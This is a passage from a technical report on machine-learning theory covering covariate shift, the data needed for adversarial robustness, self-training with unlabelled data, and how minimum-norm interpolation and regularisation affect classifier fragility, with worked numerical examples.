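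For linear models, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* proves that an unweighted fit has the lowest expected target error among all averages of fits with weights raised to different powers. The paper also uses linear models fitted to small samples of US birth records from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size from 50 to 200. At 150 records, its average gap to the best method in each trial was about 60% larger than that of no weighting. A linear model of birth weight is unlikely to be exactly correct, so the noise added by weighting probably outweighed whatever bias it removed. The paper's own method, which averages fits with different degrees of weighting and chooses the mixture from the data, did best. In simulations with a correct model, this mixture moved towards the unweighted fit as the sample grew.

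Weighting becomes worthwhile when the examples it discards are misleading. Suppose that an extra unit of footfall adds 1 to the shop's sales on days with the usual price but only 0.5 on other days. A linear model without an interaction between footfall and price is then misspecified. The plain fit approaches a footfall coefficient of 0.995, which leaves an excess error of about 0.25 on the new days however many records there are. The weighted fit approaches 0.5, and its excess error is about 0.2 at 1,000 days and keeps falling as records are added. If the extra unit adds 0.9 instead of 0.5 on the other days, the plain fit's excess error levels off at only about 0.01, and the weighted fit has a larger error until the shop has about 10,000 days of records.

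Ge and colleagues use an extreme version of this situation to prove that weighting can be optimal. Their target inputs fill a ball, and their source inputs fill a larger ball around it. One linear rule holds inside the small ball and another, unrelated rule holds outside. The analyst fits a single linear rule to everything. Source examples from outside the small ball contain no information about the target, so weighting loses nothing by dropping them, and no method beats it by more than a constant factor. This result is weaker than the one for correct models because it concerns a specially built case, whereas the lower bound for correct models holds for every source and target that meet the assumptions.

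They also give a case in which plain fitting gets the slope's sign wrong even with unlimited data. The true relationship is $y=x^2$ plus noise, the model is a straight line through the origin, and the inputs cluster around −10 in the source and 10 in the target. As the data grow, the plain fit approaches a slope of about −10, while the best slope on the target is about 10. In the shop example, sign errors become rarer as the records accumulate.

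### Small samples and large model classes

The threshold on $n$ can be high. In Ge and colleagues' linear regression example, it is of order $d$ when the shift is small but $d^3$ when the shift is large, which for 100 parameters means about a million examples, before constants. For logistic regression it is of order $d^4$ or more, though they acknowledge that this may be higher than necessary. A network large enough to be nearly correct also tends to fall outside the theorem, because it may have more parameters than training examples and often has combinations of parameters that the data do not determine at all.

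Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, study linear models with any number of parameters and any amount of data. They assume that the true coefficients lie within a known ellipsoid, which limits their overall size. Applying a linear transformation to the best estimate for the source is then optimal up to a constant factor. The transformation depends on the covariances of the source and target inputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled data.

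In the shop example, such a limit helps reduce the error. Suppose the owner knows that the price effect is at most 0.3 in either direction. Ignoring the price then adds at most 0.09 to the error, compared with 0.1 from using the estimated coefficient. Multiplying the estimate by about 0.47 lowers the worst-case error to about 0.047. The advantage disappears as the data grow and the estimate becomes more precise than the owner's prior knowledge, so this is consistent with Ge and colleagues' result. Liu and colleagues also give conditions under which stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training large networks, is nearly optimal in this linear setting.

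A correct class can also be too rich to describe with a fixed number of parameters. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study the kernel classes described earlier, assuming that the true function belongs to the class and that no input is more than $B$ times as common in the target as in the source. One natural method is to choose, among functions no more complex than the true one, the function that best fits the source data. This method is optimal without a shift, but can be much worse than the alternatives when there is one. In the worst case they construct, where $B$ grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, its error does not shrink as the sample size $n$ grows.

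Kernel ridge regression, which penalises complexity without strictly limiting it, still converges in this case, with an error of order $n^{-2/9}$ up to logarithms. It needs no weights, only an upper bound on $B$ for setting the penalty. The best penalty becomes weaker as $B$ grows, which lets the fitted function be more complex than the true one. A strict limit is harmful because the fit meets it in whatever way adds the least error on the source, which can lead to large errors at inputs that are rare in the source and common in the target. Part of the failure here therefore comes from the fitting method, because the class is correct and kernel ridge regression succeeds with the same data.

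Ma and colleagues' guarantee for the unweighted method requires a bounded density ratio. If the ratio is unbounded, they show that kernel ridge regression with capped weights is nearly optimal, provided the average squared weight is finite. The advice against weighting a correct model therefore does not automatically extend from parametric models to these larger classes.

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, extends the theory to inputs with no upper limit, where some earlier measures of shift become infinite. The new measure is the transfer function,

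$$\mathcal T(\gamma)=\mathbb E_{x\sim P_T}\big[p_S(x)^{-\gamma}\big],$$

where $p_S$ is the source density. It is large when the target often produces inputs that are rare in the source. Let $\gamma^*$ be the point beyond which it becomes infinite. For functions of one input whose slope is bounded, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/3}$ if $\gamma^*$ is at least 2/3, which is the usual rate without a shift when the inputs are bounded. Otherwise it shrinks roughly as $n^{-\gamma^*}$.

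Suppose the source density falls off as $1/x^3$ for large $x$. If the target density falls off faster, as $1/x^4$, then $\gamma^*$ is 1 and halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data. If the target density falls off as $1/x^2$, so that extreme inputs are more common than in the source, $\gamma^*$ is 1/3 and halving the error takes about 8 times as much. A nearest-neighbour method achieves these rates, up to logarithmic factors, by adjusting the number of neighbours to the local density of the data. Zamolodtchikov also considers analysts who have some labelled target examples in addition to the source sample. Often the best achievable rate is the faster of the two samples' separate rates, but for some combinations of distributions and sample sizes, using both samples gives a faster rate than either alone.

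## How much data adversarial robustness requires

A shortage of data can make a correct model fail under covariate shift. The idea that it also explains adversarial failure goes back to Schmidt and colleagues, who began with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They used adversarial training, which changes each training image, within the stated limit, to raise the model's loss as much as possible, and then trains the model on the changed image. The resulting network correctly classified almost all of the attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered test images. Such a large gap in accuracy between attacked training and test images usually means overfitting, so they asked how many examples robustness requires, even in a very simple problem.

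### Two Gaussian classes

In their main model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma g,$$

where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$ and $g$ is independent bell-shaped noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. If every entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1, each coordinate gives a faint hint of the label. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$ for some weights $w$, and the best weights are $\theta^*$ itself. To estimate them, the learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results:

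$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

Misspecification plays no part here. The log-odds of the label are exactly $2\,\theta^*\!\cdot x/\sigma^2$, so logistic regression is a correct model.

The adversary may move each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$. For noise $\sigma$ up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$, Schmidt and colleagues prove the following:

- One training example is enough, with high probability, for an ordinary error of at most 1%.
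- For a robust error of at most 1%, a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough, provided that $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/4. If $\varepsilon$ is below about $d^{-1/4}/4$, one example is enough for this too.
- When $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, no algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any learning method is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label already achieves ½.

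The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows with the dimension, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy stays at one.

### Where the square root comes from

The averaged weights are the true weights plus noise,

$$\hat w=\theta^*+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g'.$$

On a fresh example, the score $y\,\hat w\cdot x$ averages about $d$, which is a margin of 1 per coordinate. The noise in $\hat w$ has random signs, so its contributions to this score mostly cancel. The adversary prevents the cancellation by moving every coordinate against the sign of its own weight, which lowers the score by

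$$\varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^d|\hat w_j|.$$

If the noise is large, the average absolute weight is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The adversary gains about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ per coordinate, which falls below the margin of 1 once $n$ exceeds about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as $\sigma$ is at most of order $d^{1/4}$. At that upper limit, $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt d$, so robustness requires on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples.

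Suppose that $d=1{,}000{,}000$, the true weights are ±1, $\sigma=15$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. The constants in the published proofs are too cautious to cover this much noise, but the errors are easy to calculate directly:

| Training examples | Margin per coordinate | Adversary's gain per coordinate | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 5 in a million | almost 100% |
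| 5 | 1 | 1.35 | negligible | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.97 | negligible | about a third |
| 20 | 1 | 0.70 | negligible | negligible |
| 100 | 1 | 0.36 | negligible | negligible |

The classifier trained on one example would pass any ordinary test, but the adversary can make it misclassify almost every input. If the classifier had the true weights, the adversary's gain would be only 0.25. A robust linear classifier therefore exists, and the learner fails to find it only because it has too few examples. This supports Narang's view that a correct model with too little data can be fragile.

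### One perturbation for every classifier

The lower bound has to cover every possible learning method, so its proof can't rely on the weights of a particular classifier. Instead, Schmidt and colleagues consider what the training data reveal about $\theta^*$. They let its entries come from a standard bell curve. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta^*$ is then

$$\mu=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\hat w.$$

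Given the training data, a new positive example comes from a bell-shaped cloud centred on $\mu$, and a new negative example from an identical cloud centred on $-\mu$. If no entry of $\mu$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the adversary can subtract $\mu$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both clouds are then centred on zero, so nothing in the input distinguishes the classes, and any classifier built from the training data will be wrong half the time on average.

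The theorem contains a logarithm because it requires every entry of $\mu$ to fit within the limit, and the largest of many random entries is several times the typical one. With one training example and the other numbers as before, a typical entry of $\mu$ is about 0.07, but the largest of a million is about 0.33. This exceeds the limit of 0.25, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The adversary can still cancel nearly all of the difference between the classes by cutting the roughly 170 oversized entries down to 0.25, and no classifier can bring its expected robust error below about 49%.

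The same perturbation works on every example in a class and against every classifier. Researchers had already observed that perturbations designed for one neural network often fool others, and this very simple model reproduces that effect.

Because the perturbation does not depend on the individual input, it is also a distribution shift. Adding a fixed vector to all examples of a class moves the class's mean, so the lower bound also applies if the adversary can only replace $\theta^*$ with a nearby vector before the test examples are generated. In this report's terms, this is a conditional shift, because the log-odds of the label depend on $\theta^*$. A classifier with the true weights would still classify almost every shifted example correctly.

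The theorem concerns the worst shift of a given size, which must point in a direction determined by the training data. A shift that moved each coordinate of the mean up or down by 0.25 at random would typically change the one-example classifier's score by about 0.004 per coordinate, compared with a margin of 1. There is no particular reason to expect natural shifts to point in the harmful direction, so the theorem is weaker evidence about them than about attacks.

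### Binary inputs and thresholding

The need for more data also depends on the kind of input. In a second model, each input coordinate $j$ is +1 or −1 and equals $y\,\theta^*_j$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. When $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one training example is again enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%.

Suppose that $d$ is a million and $\tau$ is 0.05, so that each coordinate agrees 55% of the time. A linear classifier trained on one example has an average margin of 0.01 per coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so it almost never errs on ordinary inputs. But its weights are all ±1, so an adversary who moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can reduce the average margin by $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon=0.02$ is enough to make the classifier err on almost every input. Even the true weights have an average margin of only 0.1. Schmidt and colleagues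 prove that once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, here 0.15, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it is trained on. For smaller perturbations of order $\tau$, linear classifiers need about $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, as in the Gaussian model.

Replacing every non-negative coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1 before classifying removes the problem. An adversary with $\varepsilon$ below 1 can't change the sign of any coordinate, so this thresholding restores the original input exactly. The robust error then equals the ordinary error, and one example is enough. Thresholding doesn't change unaltered inputs, so no test on such inputs can distinguish the classifier with thresholding from the one without it.

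No such step exists for the Gaussian model, where the lower bound also covers nonlinear classifiers. The amount of data needed for robustness therefore depends on the distribution, and sometimes on whether the model class includes a suitable function. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building prior knowledge into a model could reduce this amount in other cases. Their Gaussian bound applies to methods that must work for most values of $\theta^*$, so it might not apply to a method suited to the values that occur in real images. Real images may also have less noise than the Gaussian model includes.

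### Experiments with smaller training sets

Schmidt and colleagues then tested the idea on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks on random, class-balanced subsets of increasing size, each containing the previous one. For each subset size and each strength of attack used in testing, they reported the best test accuracy among networks trained against attacks of different strengths.

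On all three sets, reaching a given accuracy took many more training examples under attack than without it. SVHN, with more than 600,000 training images, was large enough to show that ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, no known method at the time exceeded 50% accuracy even against a mild adversary, so the experiment could not show whether more training images would be enough. Researchers have since measured scaling laws for robustness on much larger training sets.

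MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, which makes them similar to the binary model. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of the network with fixed filters that threshold each pixel near black and near white. This greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. The new layer alone gave nearly the best robustness then known against changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range. The original network could have learned these filters itself, so the benefit did not come from a more expressive model. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate shades matter.

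Fawzi and colleagues had offered a rival explanation, deriving limits on robustness that hold for every classifier, including human vision, even with unlimited data. Schmidt and colleagues objected that such limits can't explain why networks fail on images that people easily recognise. The large gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 also looks more like a shortage of data than an absolute limit. This evidence is not conclusive, because a different training method might generalise better from the same images.

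### Unlabelled data

Labels are often the expensive part of a data set, but in 2019 several groups showed that the additional examples needed for robustness can be unlabelled. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used self-training. The learner first fits an ordinary classifier to a few labelled examples and uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs, then fits a new classifier to these inputs and their guessed labels.

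This works in the Gaussian model because an ordinary classifier can become accurate with far less data than it needs to become robust. In the worked example, the classifier trained on one labelled example mislabels about five inputs in a million. If it labels 100 more inputs, all 100 labels are almost certainly right, and averaging those inputs gives the same weights as 100 labelled examples would.

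The guesses don't have to be this good. If a third of them are wrong, the mislabelled inputs reduce the signal to a third of its size. The sign of $w\cdot x$ doesn't depend on the length of $w$, so only the ratio of signal to noise matters, and about nine times as many inputs restore it.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that one labelled example and a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also shows that a single label can be enough. Removing labels can't make the problem easier, so the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still holds for the total number of inputs, up to the logarithmic factor.

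The extra inputs have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues considered a mixture in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs carry any signal and the rest are noise. Self-training then needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many unlabelled inputs as it would if all of them were relevant. If one input in ten is relevant, it needs 100 times as many inputs, including ten times as many relevant ones.

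In experiments with real images, unlabelled data were nearly as useful as labelled data. Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed them from 32,000 others. Robust accuracy was 32.5% with the labelled images alone, 54.1% with the unlabelled ones added and 55.5% with all the labels restored. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, the figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. In both cases, adding the images without labels provided more than 90% of the gain from adding them with labels. Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Estimating that share requires no labels, and on test images it accounts for most of the robust error.

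Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the web to the CIFAR-10 training set and used a training method that penalises changes in the model's predictions under attack. The model was 62.5% accurate against the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for a leading method that used only the labelled images. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%.

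They also ran self-training on the same photographs without any penalty for fragility. That network had the highest ordinary accuracy, 96.4%, but a robust accuracy of zero. In the Gaussian model, plain averaging becomes robust without any special training once it has enough examples. The network had more than ten times the usual amount of data and did not become robust, so a shortage of data can't fully explain why networks are fragile, and the training objective matters too.

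### When more data is not enough

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, identifies one condition under which the Gaussian model's remedy fails. The paper studies simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input, without changing their parameters. The adversary can move the input a limited total distance, rather than a limited amount per coordinate. Ordinary prediction again needs one example to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs on the order of $\sqrt d$.

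Kumano also lets the noise differ between coordinates. If coordinate $j$ has mean signal $\mu_j$ and noise variance $\lambda_j$, and the noise is independent, the best weights are proportional to

$$\frac{\mu_j}{\lambda_j}\ \text{ for ordinary accuracy},\qquad \frac{\mu_j}{\lambda_j+t}\ \text{ for robustness},$$

where $t$ grows with the size of the perturbation. If all the variances are equal, as they are in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the two sets of weights point in the same direction, and a learner that aims only at ordinary accuracy eventually becomes robust. If the coordinates that carry signal have different variances, the best ordinary classifier relies too heavily on weak signals with little noise, which the adversary can easily overturn. Kumano proves that ordinary training then falls short of the best possible robust error even with unlimited tasks and examples, whereas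 adversarial training approaches it. More data cannot repair a best predictor that is itself fragile.

More data can also fail to help because of the fitting method. Schmidt and colleagues asked whether the number of examples that is enough to learn a linear classifier on any distribution is also enough against an adversary. Such guarantees usually depend on the VC dimension of a model class, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. An ordinary learner needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension to guarantee a small error on every distribution that some member of the class classifies perfectly. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that the same order of examples is enough for robustness, whatever perturbations the adversary uses, provided that some member of the class has no robust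 error. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result and extended it to cases where no member of the class is perfect.

This is consistent with the Gaussian lower bound, because a guarantee for every distribution has to cover the hardest one. Linear classifiers with a million weights have a VC dimension of a million, so the guarantee requires millions of examples even without an adversary. The Gaussian model is far easier, since ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about 20. Robustness can therefore require many more examples on an easy distribution without increasing the number needed on the hardest one.

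The new methods achieve these guarantees by fitting many robust classifiers to random subsets or resamples of the data and taking a majority vote. Each of these classifiers may have a weak spot within reach of almost every input, like the classifier with a hundred thin intervals described earlier, but the weak spots lie in different places, so only a minority of the classifiers misclassify any particular altered input. The methods don't choose a single classifier from the class because earlier work by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that any method of doing so can fail. Choosing the classifier that best withstands attacks on the training data, as adversarial training tries to do, can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1. Montasser also proves that the vote sometimes needs a number of classifiers exponential in the VC dimension, and that extra training data can't reduce this number.

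Relaxing the robustness requirement can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers classifiers that must withstand all but a small share of the allowed perturbations. It constructs model classes for which this weaker goal takes only as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant, while full robustness takes more. Similarly, in the Gaussian example, randomly moving each coordinate up or down by 0.25 almost never changes the prediction of the classifier trained on one example. However, withstanding nearly all perturbations offers little protection against an attacker who can search for the exceptions.

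## Fragile fits chosen from a correct model class

In the Gaussian model, no learning method could be robust with so few training examples. In the example behind Narang's reply to Steinhardt, however, a single training set can produce a robust or a fragile classifier, depending on how the learner chooses among the functions that fit it.

### Aliases on an even grid

Narang and colleagues consider inputs that are single numbers between −1 and 1. The correct label is +1 everywhere, and the $n$ training inputs are all labeled correctly and lie on an evenly spaced grid. The model adds up a constant and many sine and cosine waves, and predicts the sign of the sum. The model class includes the correct function, the constant 1. The adversary can move the input slightly but can't directly change the values of the waves.

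The class has far more waves than there are training examples, so many functions fit the data exactly. A cosine wave that completes a whole number of cycles between neighbouring training inputs equals 1 at every one of them, just as the constant does. Signal engineers call such a wave an alias of the constant. Write $t$ for the distance from a training input, as a fraction of the gap to the next one. Any function of the form

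$$f(t)=c_0+\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j\cos(2\pi jt),\qquad c_0+c_1+\dots+c_N=1,$$

matches every label, whether the constant supplies all of the sum or almost none of it.

### What the minimum-norm rule picks

A learner needs some rule for choosing among these functions. A common one is to take the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. As *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes, first-order training methods often converge to such a fit without any instruction to do so. Gradient descent on a linear least-squares problem does this if it starts from zero. In the Fourier model, each feature has a weight $w_j$, and a larger weight makes its coefficient cheaper. The rule minimises

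$$\sum_{j=0}^{N}\frac{c_j^2}{w_j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=0}^{N}c_j=1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c_j=\frac{w_j}{w_0+\dots+w_N}.$$

Waves that are not aliases get a coefficient of zero, because they add to the cost without helping to match the labels.

If the constant has weight 2 and each of 19 aliases has weight 1, the constant gets a coefficient of only 2/21, about 0.095, and each alias gets 1/21. Because the penalty squares the coefficients, one large coefficient adds more to it than many small ones. The penalty is 1/21 when the coefficients are spread this way, compared with 1/2 for the constant alone.

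The resulting function equals 1 at each training input, where all 19 waves peak together. Midway between two training inputs it is about 0.05, so the predicted label is still correct. But about 3.7% of the way from one training input to the next, the 7th to 19th waves are all negative and outweigh the constant and the six slower waves, which are still positive. The sum is about −0.13, so the predicted label is wrong. A smaller dip, to about −0.015, follows a little farther out. The dips are related to the Gibbs phenomenon, the overshoot that appears when a limited range of waves is used to approximate a sudden jump. Here the waves approximate a narrow spike at each training input.

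The fitted function is negative on about 6% of the line, so the ordinary error is about 6%. Every input lies within 0.41 of a gap of a negative stretch, so an adversary who can move inputs by half a gap can cause an error on every input, making the robust error 100%. The fit is also a very poor estimate of the true function, with a mean squared error of 0.84, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. The ordinary classification error is low despite this because it depends only on the function's sign.

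### More examples and even more features

Narang and colleagues let the number of examples grow without limit, but the number of features grows faster. Suppose that there are $n^2$ features, which gives about $n/2$ aliases, and that the constant's weight is $\sqrt n$ times that of an alias. With an adversary who can move inputs by half a gap, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Aliases | Weight on the constant | Coefficient of the constant | Ordinary error | Robust error |
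|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 7.1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.01% | 100% |

Ordinary error depends on how wide the dips are, while adversarial error persists as long as there are dips within the adversary's reach. The aliases' combined effect fades with distance from the training inputs. If the constant has weight $w$, it outweighs the aliases beyond about $1/(2\pi w)$ of a gap from the nearest training input, however many aliases there are, so ordinary error vanishes as long as $w$ keeps growing. To remove the dips altogether, $w$ has to exceed a little over a fifth of the number of aliases, and in this example the number of aliases grows faster than $w$. The perturbation the adversary needs also shrinks as examples are added, since half a gap is one millionth when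 there are a million examples.

The theorem covers a range of growth rates, with $n^p$ features and a weight of order $n^{p-q}$ on the constant:

- If $q$ is below 1, the constant keeps nearly all of its value and both errors go to 0.
- If $q$ is between 1 and $p$, ordinary error goes to 0 and robust error goes to 1.
- If $q$ is above $p$, even ordinary classification is no better than chance.

Errors are concentrated near training inputs, which also explains why ordinary accuracy is so high. In models with statistically independent features, by contrast, the unwanted features disturb predictions everywhere, and ordinary classification fails once $q$ exceeds $(p+1)/2$.

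The failure doesn't depend on the even grid, which makes the calculation exact. When the training inputs are random, the chance that a test input has no training input within $1/n$ approaches $1/e$. Narang and colleagues therefore predicted a robust error of about 63% instead of 100%, and their simulations matched this. They also found the dips when they used Legendre polynomials instead of waves. Another version used random mixtures of waves, which resembles a network with an untrained first layer. It behaves like the original if there are enough mixtures, but with few, the adversarial inputs that remain no longer cluster around the training inputs.

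### Too little data or the wrong choice of fit

Narang's reply describes this as a well-specified model with too little data, which is accurate if the set of features is fixed. In the case with 19 aliases, tripling the number of training inputs leaves only 6 aliases, the waves that still complete whole cycles between neighbouring inputs, and the fit becomes positive everywhere. With enough examples, no aliases remain and the rule returns exactly the constant 1.

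However, "insufficient" can only mean insufficient relative to the number of features. In the table, the robust error rises from 0 to 100% between 50 and 100 examples and is no lower at a million. Anyone who enlarges the model while collecting more data, as developers of neural networks usually do, could see the same result.

The more important objection is that a different rule for choosing the fit works with the original examples and the same model class. With 19 aliases, raising the constant's weight from 2 to 5 removes every negative dip. That choice relies on knowing the answer, but a general preference for smooth functions also works. If the constant keeps its weight of 2 and the $j$-th alias gets a weight of $1/j^2$, the fit never falls below about 0.33. Xie, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Overparameterization and generalization error*, studied Fourier models on an evenly spaced grid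 and found that a norm penalising high frequencies recovers smooth functions better than the plain norm.

The aliases fit the training labels as well as the constant does, so nothing in the data favours the constant, which the smooth rule picks by assumption. A richer sample would settle the matter without that assumption. But an alias changes sign between neighbouring training inputs. If the truth were an alias, the correct label would change within the range of the adversary's perturbations, and no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Asking for a robust classifier therefore already assumes that the truth varies slowly, and a rule that gives fast waves nearly the same weight as the constant does not use that assumption.

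The selection rule is therefore the better explanation. When there are few examples relative to features, many models fit the training data exactly, and the rule determines whether the learner gets a fragile one. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, every rule needs more examples to produce a robust model. Narang and colleagues call their explanation "estimation-centric", and they consider it optimistic because it implies that changing the learning process could produce robust models.

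### The same bias in neural networks

The Fourier model learns only the linear coefficients on its fixed features. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for two-layer networks that also learn their features. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, each with a single label, and the cluster centres are far apart and nearly at right angles.

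Frei and colleagues analyse gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the network's parameters approaches that of a stationary point of another minimum-norm problem, which is to find the smallest parameters that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. Frei and colleagues prove that every network at such a stationary point classifies new examples well but is fragile, whatever its width.

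A linear classifier shows why. Suppose $d$ is a million and there are 100 clusters, with centres exactly at right angles to one another and 1,000 units from the origin. The points in each cluster lie within about one unit of its centre. The simplest linear classifier adds up the centres of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones. It is accurate, but its output responds to movement towards any of the 100 centres. An adversary can change the label by combining small steps along all these directions, moving the input about 100 units in total. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would withstand movements of up to about 700 units. Frei and colleagues show that the trained networks, though not linear, can be fooled by movements as small as those that fool the linear classifier, up to a constant factor, provided that each label has a substantial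 fraction of the clusters.

A robust network of the same type can also be constructed, with one unit for each cluster that stays inactive on all the others. In this example, the theorem applies from about 19,000 training examples up to a limit that grows faster than any power of $d$. The nearest-example rule is robust on the same data, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation for the fragility. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already proved a comparable result for perturbations of the training examples themselves, and *Feature Averaging* (2024) also traces fragility to an implicit bias of gradient descent.

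These theorems concern two-layer networks and well-separated clusters. They show that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one is available, but not how much of the fragility of large image classifiers arises this way. Narang and colleagues see a link to underspecified pipelines, in which training could return many predictors with equal test scores.

### Stopping short of an exact fit

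If the trouble comes from the choice among exact fits, one remedy is to accept a slightly inexact fit. Regularisation does this by penalising large coefficients in the training loss or by stopping training early. Its usual purpose is to avoid fitting noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) asked whether it also helps when the labels are noise-free.

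Their regression model has a linear truth with weights $\theta^*$ of length 1, inputs with independent standard normal coordinates, and more coordinates than examples. The adversary can move an input a total distance $\varepsilon$, but only at right angles to $\theta^*$, so the correct output never changes. Let $A$ be the squared error of the fitted weights along $\theta^*$, and $B$ the squared length of the part at right angles to it. The ordinary risk is $A+B$, and the robust risk is

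$$A+(1+\varepsilon^2)B+\sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,B\,(A+B)}.$$

The adversary can exploit only $B$, so $B$ counts for more in the robust risk. Ridge regression shrinks the fitted weights by adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times their squared length, which reduces $B$ and increases $A$.

With twice as many coordinates as examples and $\varepsilon=0.4$, their formulas give the following for large samples:

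| Fit | $A$ | $B$ | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Ridge, $\lambda=0.2$ | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The penalty makes ordinary predictions slightly worse and robust ones slightly better, so a developer who chose $\lambda$ by ordinary test error would set it to zero. This example has no noise, so the small gain in robustness can't come from removing it.

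Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in adversarially trained linear classifiers. When the data had eight times as many coordinates as examples, continuing to weaken the penalty well after the classifier had fitted every attacked training example made it substantially worse on new data. Stopping early prevented this. In one experiment, flipping some training labels made the unpenalised classifier more robust, because it could no longer fit every training example. They don't recommend flipping labels, since a well-chosen penalty on the same data did even better.

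Regularisation does not help in every case. In the Fourier example on an even grid, a ridge penalty with the same feature weights multiplies the entire fit by a single number between 0 and 1. Every negative dip stays negative, so the classifier doesn't change. Stopping gradient descent early has the same effect if training starts from zero. Fixing the problem there takes a different kind of penalty, such as one on fast waves, rather than a stronger ridge penalty. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) studies linear regression with noisy labels in cases of benign overfitting, where an exact fit to the noisy data still predicts well on ordinary inputs. It proves that no ridge penalty in these cases makes both the ordinary and adversarial risks small.

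### When the labels are noisy

When labels are noisy, a better rule for selecting a fit may not be enough to make it robust. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) consider every method that fits the training data exactly, assuming only that the true function is smooth and the inputs are spread fairly evenly. An exact fit must pass through each noisy label. An adversary who can move a test input onto a training input can therefore make the prediction wrong by that label's full noise, however the fit behaves elsewhere. If several training inputs are within reach, the adversary can pick the one with the most noise.

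More data then increases adversarial error, because more training inputs come within reach of a perturbation. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". In one of their simulations, as the number of examples rose from 80 to 300, the adversarial error of an interpolating method rose from 1.2 to 2.2, while that of a standard smoothing method fell from 0.19 to 0.12. Yet the interpolating method converges at the best possible rate on ordinary inputs.

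They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, its ordinary error rose by 14% and its adversarial error more than doubled. Adversarial error tended to reach its minimum earlier in training than ordinary error, so a developer who stops training when ordinary error is lowest may stop too late for robustness.

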